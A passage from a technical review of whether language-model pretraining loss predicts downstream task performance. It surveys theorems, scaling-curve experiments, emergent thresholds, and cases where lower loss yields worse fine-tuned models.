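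The constants are large, however. The theorem requires Γ to be below 6, and the other two quantities can't exceed 1, so the upper bound on the error rate is always more than 8ε. The bound is therefore above 16% for an excess loss of 0.02 nats, and above 100% for Chinchilla's estimated 0.16. The anchor vector also fitted less well in GPT-2 Medium and one of the smaller OPT models, and nobody has explained why it exists. The theorem covers only tasks that depend on a small set of words, so it excludes tasks that need several rounds of reasoning.

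Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study how similar two models' features must be when their predictions are similar. If the models make exactly the same predictions, and their features and word vectors are varied enough, an invertible linear transformation turns one model's features into the other's. Any linear classifier on one model's features then has an exact equivalent on the other's. The variety condition is easy to meet in a model like GPT-2, which has far more tokens than features.

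Models whose predictions are only almost equal need not have similar features. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while their features stay fixed and unrelated by any linear transformation. They shuffle which word vector belongs to which word, move the features to match, and then lengthen the word vectors until both models are nearly certain of the same answer. Much of real text is too unpredictable for a good model to be that certain, so the construction fits image classifiers better than language models. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar features in image classifiers with similar accuracy. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar features, which gives some reason to expect the problem to shrink with scale.

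### Models of text with hidden causes

Other theorists assume that a specific process produces the text. *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2021) uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from one word to the next and each state has its own word probabilities. The downstream task is to classify a text by its likely initial hidden state.

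Suppose there are two states, praise and complaint, and the word "good" has a probability of 0.3 under praise and 0.1 under complaint. If a perfect predictor gives "good" a probability of 0.25, the probability of praise must be 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25. With more states, finding their probabilities means solving a set of linear equations, which can be done whenever no state's word probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. Wei and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a linear classifier on the model's predictions solves the task exactly.

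The condition requires at least as many words as hidden states, but according to the paper, realistic text probably has more states than words. With prompt tuning, which trains an extra input vector along with the classifier, the condition only has to hold for the states relevant to the task. The other assumptions are also far from practice. The model must predict perfectly, so the theorem doesn't cover small errors. The model also predicts missing words from the text on both sides, unlike the models behind current assistants.

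*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses a similar process to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Each pretraining document has a hidden concept that governs its structure. A short biography, for instance, might give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Predicting a document well requires inferring its concept from the text so far. After a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads to "Polish".

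Each example shifts the odds between concepts. If every example is four times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, five examples reduce the rival's odds by a factor of 1,024. The transitions between examples add misleading evidence, because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that if the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the transitions, accuracy approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows.

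They tested the theory on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text with five concepts. Accuracy improved when prompts had more examples or longer ones. Learning failed when the pretraining text had only one concept, and when the prompts used concepts missing from that text. The theory assumes a perfect fit to the pretraining data, so it can't explain why larger Transformers (the standard type of language model) did better than smaller ones with the same loss.

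Later work loosens some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a bound on in-context error of ln(*N*)/*T* for *N* possible concepts and a context of *T* tokens. A simple calculation shows why this form is plausible. If the right concept accounts for a share *w* of documents, an ideal predictor's total loss over a document is at most ln(1/*w*) nats higher than that of a predictor that knows the concept from the start. For a concept found in one document in 1,000, that is at most 6.9 nats for the whole document. Rarity therefore adds little to an ideal predictor's loss, and the rare-context problem comes from models being imperfect.

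Real text doesn't come from a small hidden Markov model, and nobody can list the concepts in a web-scale corpus. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the earlier Bayesian work as confined to toy domains and presents a Bayesian account for large models.

### From training text to new text

All these theorems concern a model's loss on the true distribution of text, whereas training lowers its loss on a particular sample. The difference between these two losses is the generalisation gap. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on this gap based on the model's compressed size. If that size is small relative to the amount of training text, the model can't have memorised much of the text.

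With 20 training tokens per parameter and each parameter rounded to 3 bits, the description takes about 0.15 bits per training token. In the paper's worked example, the limit on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token. About 1.2 of this comes from the length of the description, 0.5 from a correction that prevents unlimited losses on single tokens, 0.1 from the rounding, and 0.03 from the variation in loss between tokens.

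The result is meaningful because blind guessing would have a loss of about 11 nats, but 1.8 nats is still more than ten times Chinchilla's entire estimated excess loss. With an excess of 1.8 nats, Pinsker's inequality only limits the total variation distance to 0.95, so combining this theorem with the one on natural tasks guarantees almost nothing. Developers can measure held-out loss directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining why larger models don't overfit more.

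Finzi and colleagues found that the bound improved with scale on Pythia models, though they left out the largest model because it no longer worked after rounding. A separate argument suggests that the information a model absorbs during training grows more slowly than its training data, so the gap should keep shrinking. The argument relies on the observed shape of the scaling law, which the theory doesn't explain. The assumption of 20 tokens per parameter is less of a problem, because training a model of the same size on more text makes the bound tighter.

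*On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, based on how well a class of models can fit random noise. Its bound for Transformers depends on the number of training sequences, their maximum length and the number of parameters. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) derives further bounds, but assumes that each token depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones, which isn't true of long documents.

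The bound from Finzi and colleagues covers predicting a single token after a passage of natural text. It doesn't limit how much worse a model's own long answers may be than human text. Coverage, the chance of sampling a good answer, requires separate theorems.

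## How closely loss tracks task scores in practice

The theorems guarantee little at the excess losses of real models, so the evidence for transfer comes mostly from experiments. In many of these, researchers fit two curves. The first predicts loss from training compute, such as the Chinchilla formula, and the second predicts a task score from loss. Researchers can combine them to forecast a model's score before training it.

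The second curve makes sense only if models with the same loss get the same score, however they reached that loss. For example, a small model trained on a lot of text would have to do as well on the task as a large model trained on less, if their losses were equal.

### Models with equal losses

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this assumption in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by training more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. The models shared an architecture, a tokenizer and a training corpus that was four parts English to one part Chinese. The team tested them on 12 datasets, six in each language, covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, pronoun reference, exam questions and math word problems.

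The team trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested each about every 43 billion tokens. For each dataset, the three models' results fell on the same curve when score was plotted against loss. Results from the other 28 models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, mostly fell on the same curves.

The correlation between loss and score was −0.994 both for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and for HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. For exam questions and mathematical problems, the correlation ranged from −0.83 to −0.90. Loss and score both change steadily during training, so they would correlate even if neither determined the other. The overlap between models of different sizes is therefore better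 evidence. Du and colleagues found a similar overlap in published results for Meta's first LLaMA models, apart from an early stretch of the largest model's training.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, also from 2024, reports that average benchmark scores rise in a nearly straight line as models compress text into fewer bits per character. The correlation between bits per character and score was −0.951 for TriviaQA, −0.890 for MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and −0.881 for HellaSwag. For each coding benchmark, it was between −0.9 and −1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so about a fifth of the variation between models on MMLU and HellaSwag was left unexplained.

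The MMLU correlation strengthened to −0.930 when the team measured compression on textbooks rather than general web text. This suggests that loss tracks task scores more closely when it is measured on text that resembles the task. A follow-up, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), objects that earlier work treated code as another kind of natural language, although code has strict syntax and formally defined abstractions.

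### Forecasting a larger model

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, carried out both steps of the method. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of mostly web text called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Their second curve was

$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

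where Err is the average share of questions that a model gets wrong, *L* is its loss, and ε, *k* and γ are constants fitted to the data. A model with a very high loss has an error rate of about ε. As the loss falls, each further reduction removes more error than the last. If γ were 1, for example, a fall of 0.1 nats would remove 2.7 times as much error at a loss of 2 as at a loss of 3. This fits Branwen's argument that the small gains late in training are worth the most.

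The team fitted the curve to six runs, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. Here are the misses for each training collection, as a percentage of the model's actual error rate:

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
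| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and in LAMBADA the model must predict the last word of a passage. A miss of 25.7% is large. If the model got 40% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, the forecast would be off by about 10 percentage points.

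Forecasts of the averages were more accurate because misses in opposite directions cancel out. But the 0.05% error must be partly luck, since it grew to 10.64% when the team left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. Predicting the loss itself was much easier. Forecasts for two large runs came within 0.7% of the actual loss, and one of those forecasts was based on runs that used only a 300th as much compute.

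The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, and they report that adding harder tasks such as MMLU did not invalidate their results. But the headline forecast covers only tasks that small models can already partly do.

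### Gains near the floor

A model can keep getting better at a task while its loss curve flattens out. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues took models pretrained to generate images and fine-tuned them (trained them further, on labelled examples) to classify images. They reported that classification kept improving smoothly even as the generative loss approached its estimated floor.

As in the Chinchilla example above, excess loss can fall by a large fraction while total loss barely changes. The image result therefore supports using excess loss to judge how much a model has improved. It is weaker evidence about what a pretrained model can do on its own, because the classifiers also learned from labelled pictures.

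### Why accuracy jumps when loss doesn't

Task scores often stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb quickly. Some of this comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if it produces all ten. The chance of success is the product of the ten probabilities. If the tokens are equally likely and average 4.5 bytes each, the score changes with the loss like this:

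| Probability of each correct token | Bits per byte on the answer | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.11 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.07 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.03 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.02 | 60% |

The loss on the answer halves between the first two rows, but the improvement would be almost invisible on a test of 100 questions. The later, smaller reductions in loss produce nearly all of the visible gain. Gadre and colleagues trace this argument to Schaeffer and others, who give the error on an answer of ℓ tokens as roughly 1 − PP^(−ℓ), where PP is the model's perplexity. This formula is a special case of Gadre and colleagues' own curve, with ε and *k* set to 1 and γ to the length of the answer.

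A model gets no credit on a multiple-choice question while a wrong option is even slightly more probable than the right one, and full credit as soon as the right one becomes the most probable. The average score rises gradually as loss falls if the questions vary in difficulty, because the model starts getting them right at different losses, but it jumps if most questions are about equally hard.

For this reason, researchers often give a model the question and measure its loss on the correct answer, usually in bits per byte. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) and Meta's work on Llama 3 used this kind of measure to predict accuracy in two steps. They predicted the loss on a particular task from compute, then predicted accuracy from that task loss instead of from the general pretraining loss.

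Researchers now commonly judge small models by their loss, because the models' task accuracy is often near chance. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the accuracy of a 150-million-parameter model so noisy that they used it only to corroborate the held-out loss.

A lower loss on the correct answer doesn't always mean the model is better at choosing it. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 4%, while that of a wrong answer rises from 3% to 6%. The loss on the right answer falls by one bit, but the model still chooses the wrong one. Bits per byte is smoother than accuracy partly because it ignores the probabilities of the wrong answers, which also affect accuracy.

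### Abilities that appear below a threshold

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, with no gradual improvement in between. Schaeffer and others argued that the scoring method creates this jump. If so, a smoother score should make the jump disappear, and Du and colleagues tested whether it does.

Scores on eight of Du and colleagues' 12 datasets improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Chance is about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the threshold, because RACE, another multiple-choice exam dataset, didn't show one. RACE asks about a passage given to the model, and Du and colleagues suggest that its questions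 are easier.

The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, began to improve earlier, but a model can improve this score without gaining any knowledge, just by becoming less sure of its guesses. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75 (lower is better).

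This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump, but the smoother scores covered only the exam questions, and the argument about long answers applies best to the math problems. None of the 28 smaller runs got clearly above chance on these four datasets, so the evidence for a shared threshold comes mainly from three training runs. The value of 2.2 is also specific to this corpus and tokenizer.

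If such thresholds are real, they limit forecasting. Someone who had tested only models with losses above 2.2 would have seen no sign that a slightly better model could answer exam questions, and the same could happen with a hazardous capability.

### How the training data changes the curve

The early studies mostly compared models trained in the same way. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what happens to the curve when developers change something. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training, and related the loss on general text, $L_x$, to the loss on correct task answers, $L_y$:

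$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$E_x$ is the lowest loss a model can reach on the general text after training on a given corpus, $E_y$ is the lowest it can reach on the task, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the two excess losses shrink in proportion.

Changing the parameter count, context length, learning rate or learning-rate schedule left the curve almost unchanged. Changing the tokenizer or replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, shifted it slightly. Changing the training corpus moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from a corpus had a visible effect.

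A few of the paper's results show how much the corpus matters. All the models below are Transformers with 417 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens each. FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for its educational value, C4 is more general web text, and The Pile is a mixture of sources, used here without copyrighted material.

| Training corpus | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
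|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The first two models have the same average loss on text, but the one trained on C4 has more than twice the loss on correct MMLU answers. It does slightly better on HellaSwag, which is about everyday events. The model trained on The Pile has the lowest average loss on text but does worse on the tasks than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Switching between Transformer and Mamba models of about the same size changed average task loss by at most 0.16, while switching the corpus changed it by up to 0.74.

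Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to similar losses will do about equally well on downstream tasks, but they measured performance on those tasks mostly by loss. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as well as it did on any other task. This is compatible with the flat scores that Du and colleagues found. A model can get better at predicting the wording of a correct answer without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones.

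Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) extend the result to models trained on the same documents many times, which matters because developers are running short of new text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, they trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of one corpus. Some runs repeated the documents, sometimes more than 60 times. Others added paraphrases written by a small language model, which rewrote each document as questions and answers, a table or a math problem.

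Qin and colleagues plotted task results against held-out loss in bits per byte. For tasks too hard for such small models, including math and programming, they measured bits per byte on the correct answer. For five easier tasks, they used average accuracy. In both plots, the runs with repeated and paraphrased text fell on a single curve. They conclude that held-out loss predicts downstream capability regardless of the training setting.

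That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Every run drew on the same source documents, so the experiment shows that loss accounts for the effects of reusing a corpus in different ways. It doesn't test different corpora, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found to matter most. Still, the result wasn't guaranteed, because turning prose into tables and question lists changes the training text considerably.

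*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence, from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Min kept a pool of 1 billion tokens fixed and improved how the models trained on it, for example by cutting the documents into new sequences on each pass. The changes lowered both the held-out loss and the bits per byte on HellaSwag at all three model sizes.

### When the curve doesn't fit

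The main challenge to this work comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined all 46 tasks in the data from Gadre and colleagues, including the 29 that the original forecasts left out. On only 18 tasks (39%) did performance follow a nearly straight line after they transformed the loss, for example by exponentiating it.

The figure therefore counts tasks in one set of experiments. It doesn't mean that forecasts are right 39% of the time, or that lower loss helps on only 39% of tasks. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups:

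- inverse, where larger models do worse
- nonmonotonic, where performance changes direction
- noisy, where any improvement is very uneven
- trendless
- breakthrough, where performance stays flat and then rises quickly

Models do improve on the breakthrough tasks, but a straight line fitted to the flat part of the curve would not predict the improvement. Some of the trendless tasks may have been too hard for models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The 39% figure could change with larger models, but it is a reason for caution when forecasting performance on a new task from small ones.

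Average performance can also be predictable when performance on individual tasks is irregular. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, was one of the 17 tasks in the successful forecast, but performance on it alone was nonmonotonic in the same experiments.

The choice of text for measuring loss can even reverse a comparison between models. At a given loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama did better at answering questions in a conversation than models trained on C4. At a given loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 did better. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, so a model trained on C4 has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code. Neither result shows which corpus is better in general.

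Small changes in experimental setup also affected the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks with those from a second project that used some of the same corpora, and show three tasks on which the trends differed. CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in the second project, which gave models more answer options. A set of yes-or-no questions lost its visible trend in the second project, but only because its models covered a narrower range of losses.

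### Comparing models without forecasting scores

Many of these failures involve changing the corpus, changing the test or extrapolating, and a developer choosing between two model designs may not need to do any of these. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the 2026 paper cited above for its tuning results, Lourie and colleagues accept that downstream forecasts are unreliable but still judge designs by loss. They rely on what they call the perplexity–capability correspondence, the claim that capabilities depend only on pretraining loss when the training data are fixed.

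If designs with the same loss have the same capabilities, a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every capability with less compute. The developer can choose it without knowing which capabilities appear at which loss. The comparison would hold even if a capability appeared at an unpredictable threshold, because both designs would cross that threshold at the same loss.

The team checked the correspondence on two versions of the Transformer that place their normalisation layers differently. These layers keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range. The models had between 4 and 134 million parameters. On several tasks, including ARC-Easy, accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both versions.

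Such small models show progress only on easy tasks, so this is modest support for a claim about every capability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues provide broader support, though mostly at a few hundred million parameters. Architecture, regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) and very long training are known to cause exceptions, even when the data are the same. Lourie and colleagues advise checking the correspondence between loss and task scores on a few tasks each time, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. They also say that changing the data breaks the correspondence.

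The evidence therefore supports using loss to predict average scores across tasks when the models were trained on the same data mix and smaller models can already partly do the tasks. It doesn't support using loss to predict the score on a single task, especially when the models were trained on different data.

Safety questions often require this kind of prediction, because they can concern a single ability, such as recognising a dangerous request, and developers often change their data between one model and the next. In the table above, two models with the same average loss on text had very different losses on exam answers. A new data mix could likewise weaken a protective capability or strengthen a hazardous one without changing the average loss, so developers have to test these capabilities directly.

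## When models with equal or lower loss turn out worse

Even with the same training data, a model with lower loss can turn out worse. Most known cases appear only after further training, for example to follow instructions.

### Flat and sharp solutions

A large network can make the same predictions with many different parameter settings. These settings can produce different internal features, as in the logit-shift example above, and some features are more useful for other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences among models that had almost reached the lowest possible loss.

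Nobody knows that minimum for real text, so the team generated three datasets: one from a random grammar, one from a hidden Markov model, and one from OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The team could then calculate the true probabilities and check how close each trained model came to them. These models had between 2 million and 730 million parameters and predicted a missing token from the text on both sides of it.

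The team often compared models with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's features while the model stays fixed. At nearly equal loss, scaling up the models raised the probe's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the hidden Markov data and 2.0 on the OPT text. Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling added 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 on the hidden Markov data.

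The team also changed the training algorithm, adding a second objective designed to make the features less useful without changing the predictions. These are the results on the grammar data, where the lowest possible loss is 3.196 nats:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
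| True probabilities used as features | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

In the last row, the probe received the exact probabilities of the missing tokens instead of a trained network's features. These probabilities have the lowest possible loss but are the worst features of the three. Trained features must therefore contain useful information that the probabilities lack, or present information in a form the probe can use more easily, and the theorem on natural tasks can't explain that advantage. The model in the middle row was deliberately made worse, so its result shows that two models with the same loss can differ by seven points, but not that ordinary training produces such gaps.

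Liu and colleagues use the flatness of the loss surface to explain all three results. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. A smaller trace means a flatter solution.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, tends to end up at flat solutions because it works from small random batches of text. After "She ordered a cup of", a batch containing "tea" pushes the parameters one way and a batch containing "coffee" pushes them back, even if the model's probabilities are already perfect. The parameters therefore never stop moving. An example with two parameters shows where this movement leads:

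$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(y)\,x^2$$

The loss is zero wherever *x* is zero, so the solutions form the floor of a valley that runs in the *y* direction. The steepness of the valley's walls is *h*(*y*). If noise keeps *x* moving around zero with variance *s*², the average slope in the *y* direction is ½*h*′(*y*)*s*². Training therefore drifts along the floor towards places where the walls are less steep, which it would not do without noise.

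The paper proves a general version of this for models at the lowest possible loss. The drift is slow, since halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps it takes. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate, but the experiments used AdamW, a more complex optimiser. The same idea could explain why size helps. A large network can reproduce any smaller one by duplicating its parameters, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller network's.

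The measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The theory mostly doesn't explain why flat solutions should transfer better. Liu and colleagues prove that they do, but only for a one-layer network and an artificial language of matching brackets, where the flattest solution counts the brackets and sharper ones memorise sentences with random features.

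Flatness also failed to predict downstream performance in chemistry. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to predict missing symbols in the written formulas of molecules. The trace fell steadily throughout pretraining, but performance on chemical tasks levelled off or got worse, so a developer who measured progress by flatness instead of loss would still have been misled.

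### Weight decay

Developers can affect how well a base model learns from further training through weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta' - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

Here θ is the parameter before the step, θ′ is its value after the ordinary update, γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting, usually 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0004, a weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.004% of each parameter per step, and 1.0 removes 0.04%.

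Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained groups of models that differed only in this setting. They then fine-tuned the models on several kinds of task, including six collections of reasoning problems with worked solutions. The setting with the lowest validation loss was often not the one that gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning:

| Model design | Training tokens per parameter | Setting with the lowest loss | Setting with the best reasoning |
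|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The agreement at 4 billion parameters means little, because the team tried only three settings at that size (0, 0.1 and 1.0).

Loss and later performance conflict most clearly in the last group. Its models had losses of 2.6088 nats at a setting of 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0, yet the two with higher losses did noticeably better than the first after fine-tuning. The largest gap, 0.098 nats, is about the improvement the corrected Chinchilla formula would give for doubling both the parameters and the data of a model this size, although the comparison is rough because the tokenizers and training texts differ.

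Before fine-tuning, the same three models averaged 61%, 60% and 56% on five common benchmarks, the order their losses would suggest. But the model with the lowest loss and the highest average was the worst of the three at reasoning after fine-tuning.

Han and colleagues call the ability to learn from further training plasticity, and offer three possible reasons why weight decay improves it:

- A linear probe could read sentiment and news topics more accurately from the features of models with more weight decay. Fine-tuning may therefore start from better-organised information.
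- A setting of 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to. A lower rank means a simpler pattern, which may be less tied to details of the pretraining text.
- The gap between validation and training loss shrank, so the models had overfitted their training text less.

The experiments establish that weight decay improves fine-tuning, because only weight decay varied within each group, but the three explanations rest on correlations, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The benefit persisted across 216 fine-tuned models with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay during fine-tuning.

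### Training for too long

Developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla findings recommend, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that too much pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune.

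"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" compares saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. Before tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions, as measured by AlpacaEval, and about 2% worse on the science questions in ARC. It performed roughly as well as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no benefit that remained after instruction tuning.

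The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop is only 2% or 3%. The effect depends on the task. When the team trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving those answers but eventually lowered scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as in length of training, which makes them harder to compare. The team therefore trained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. As training length increased, the loss after adding noise fell while the models' improvement outweighed this damage, then rose once the damage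 grew faster.

A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. The network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. In the idealised case, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2$$

where *d* is the width of the network and γ² is now the variance of the noise. The second term is the improvement from learning the feature, and the first is the extra damage that noise can do once the feature exists. Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, learning the weak feature would have lowered the loss by 0.04. Late training adds mostly weak features, each of which helps the base model a little and makes it more fragile.

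Fine-tuning changes parameters less randomly than noise does, but with a fixed learning rate the pattern was the same. A smaller learning rate limits both the damage and how much the model can learn. When the team chose the best learning rate for each of six fine-tuning tasks, long pretraining eventually hurt performance on two of the tasks. It also hurt prediction of general web text after fine-tuning on four of them.

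These results seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who found that longer training improved transfer. For small random noise in the weights, the average rise in loss is half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian, so the two teams measured closely related properties and saw them move in opposite directions. Springer and colleagues argue that the results don't conflict because pretraining on web text rarely converges. Liu's theory covers only the drift after the loss stops falling. This argument may be right, but it is incomplete because the trace in the chemical models fell while their loss was still falling.

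The team did not find the effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. Llama 3's ratio of 1,900 is closer to OLMo-1B's, but nobody has shown that this ratio determines when the decline begins.

### Depth and width

The evidence on architecture is weaker. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained two ordinary 3-billion-parameter Transformers on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 128 layers, and the other had 512 layers but was half as wide. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but the two models' average scores on 14 benchmarks were almost the same, at 52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one.

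That average is effectively a tie, but it hides differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | Wide model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 35.3 | 38.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 51.5 | 52.9 |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 24.4 | 22.8 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 65.9 | 64.9 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.3 | 67.0 |

The wide model did better on LAMBADA, the test most like pretraining, as expected from its lower loss. The deep model did better on math, perhaps because more layers allow more successive computation steps per token. But it was worse at the programming problems, so depth didn't help with everything that requires reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a narrow, deep Transformer beat a wide, shallow one with the same loss.

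Chen and Wei found another mismatch between loss and performance when they tested KEEL, their design for very deep networks. KEEL moves the normalisation layers and strengthens the connections that carry information past each layer. At a low learning rate, an ordinary deep Transformer had a slightly lower training loss than KEEL but also a lower average score, 49.5 against 50.5.

Both comparisons use training loss, whereas the single-curve studies mostly used held-out loss. If the models saw some passages more than once, their training loss could have fallen without any improvement in predicting new text. The wide and deep models also had different learning rates, and the scores have no error bars. The result shows only that a clearly lower training loss brought no overall gain. Under these conditions, a gap of 0.1 points is no evidence that the wide model was worse overall.

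### Data that don't fit the task

Mismatches are larger and easier to explain when the pretraining data have little to do with the task. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on text in one or two languages and then fine-tuned it to translate. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation.

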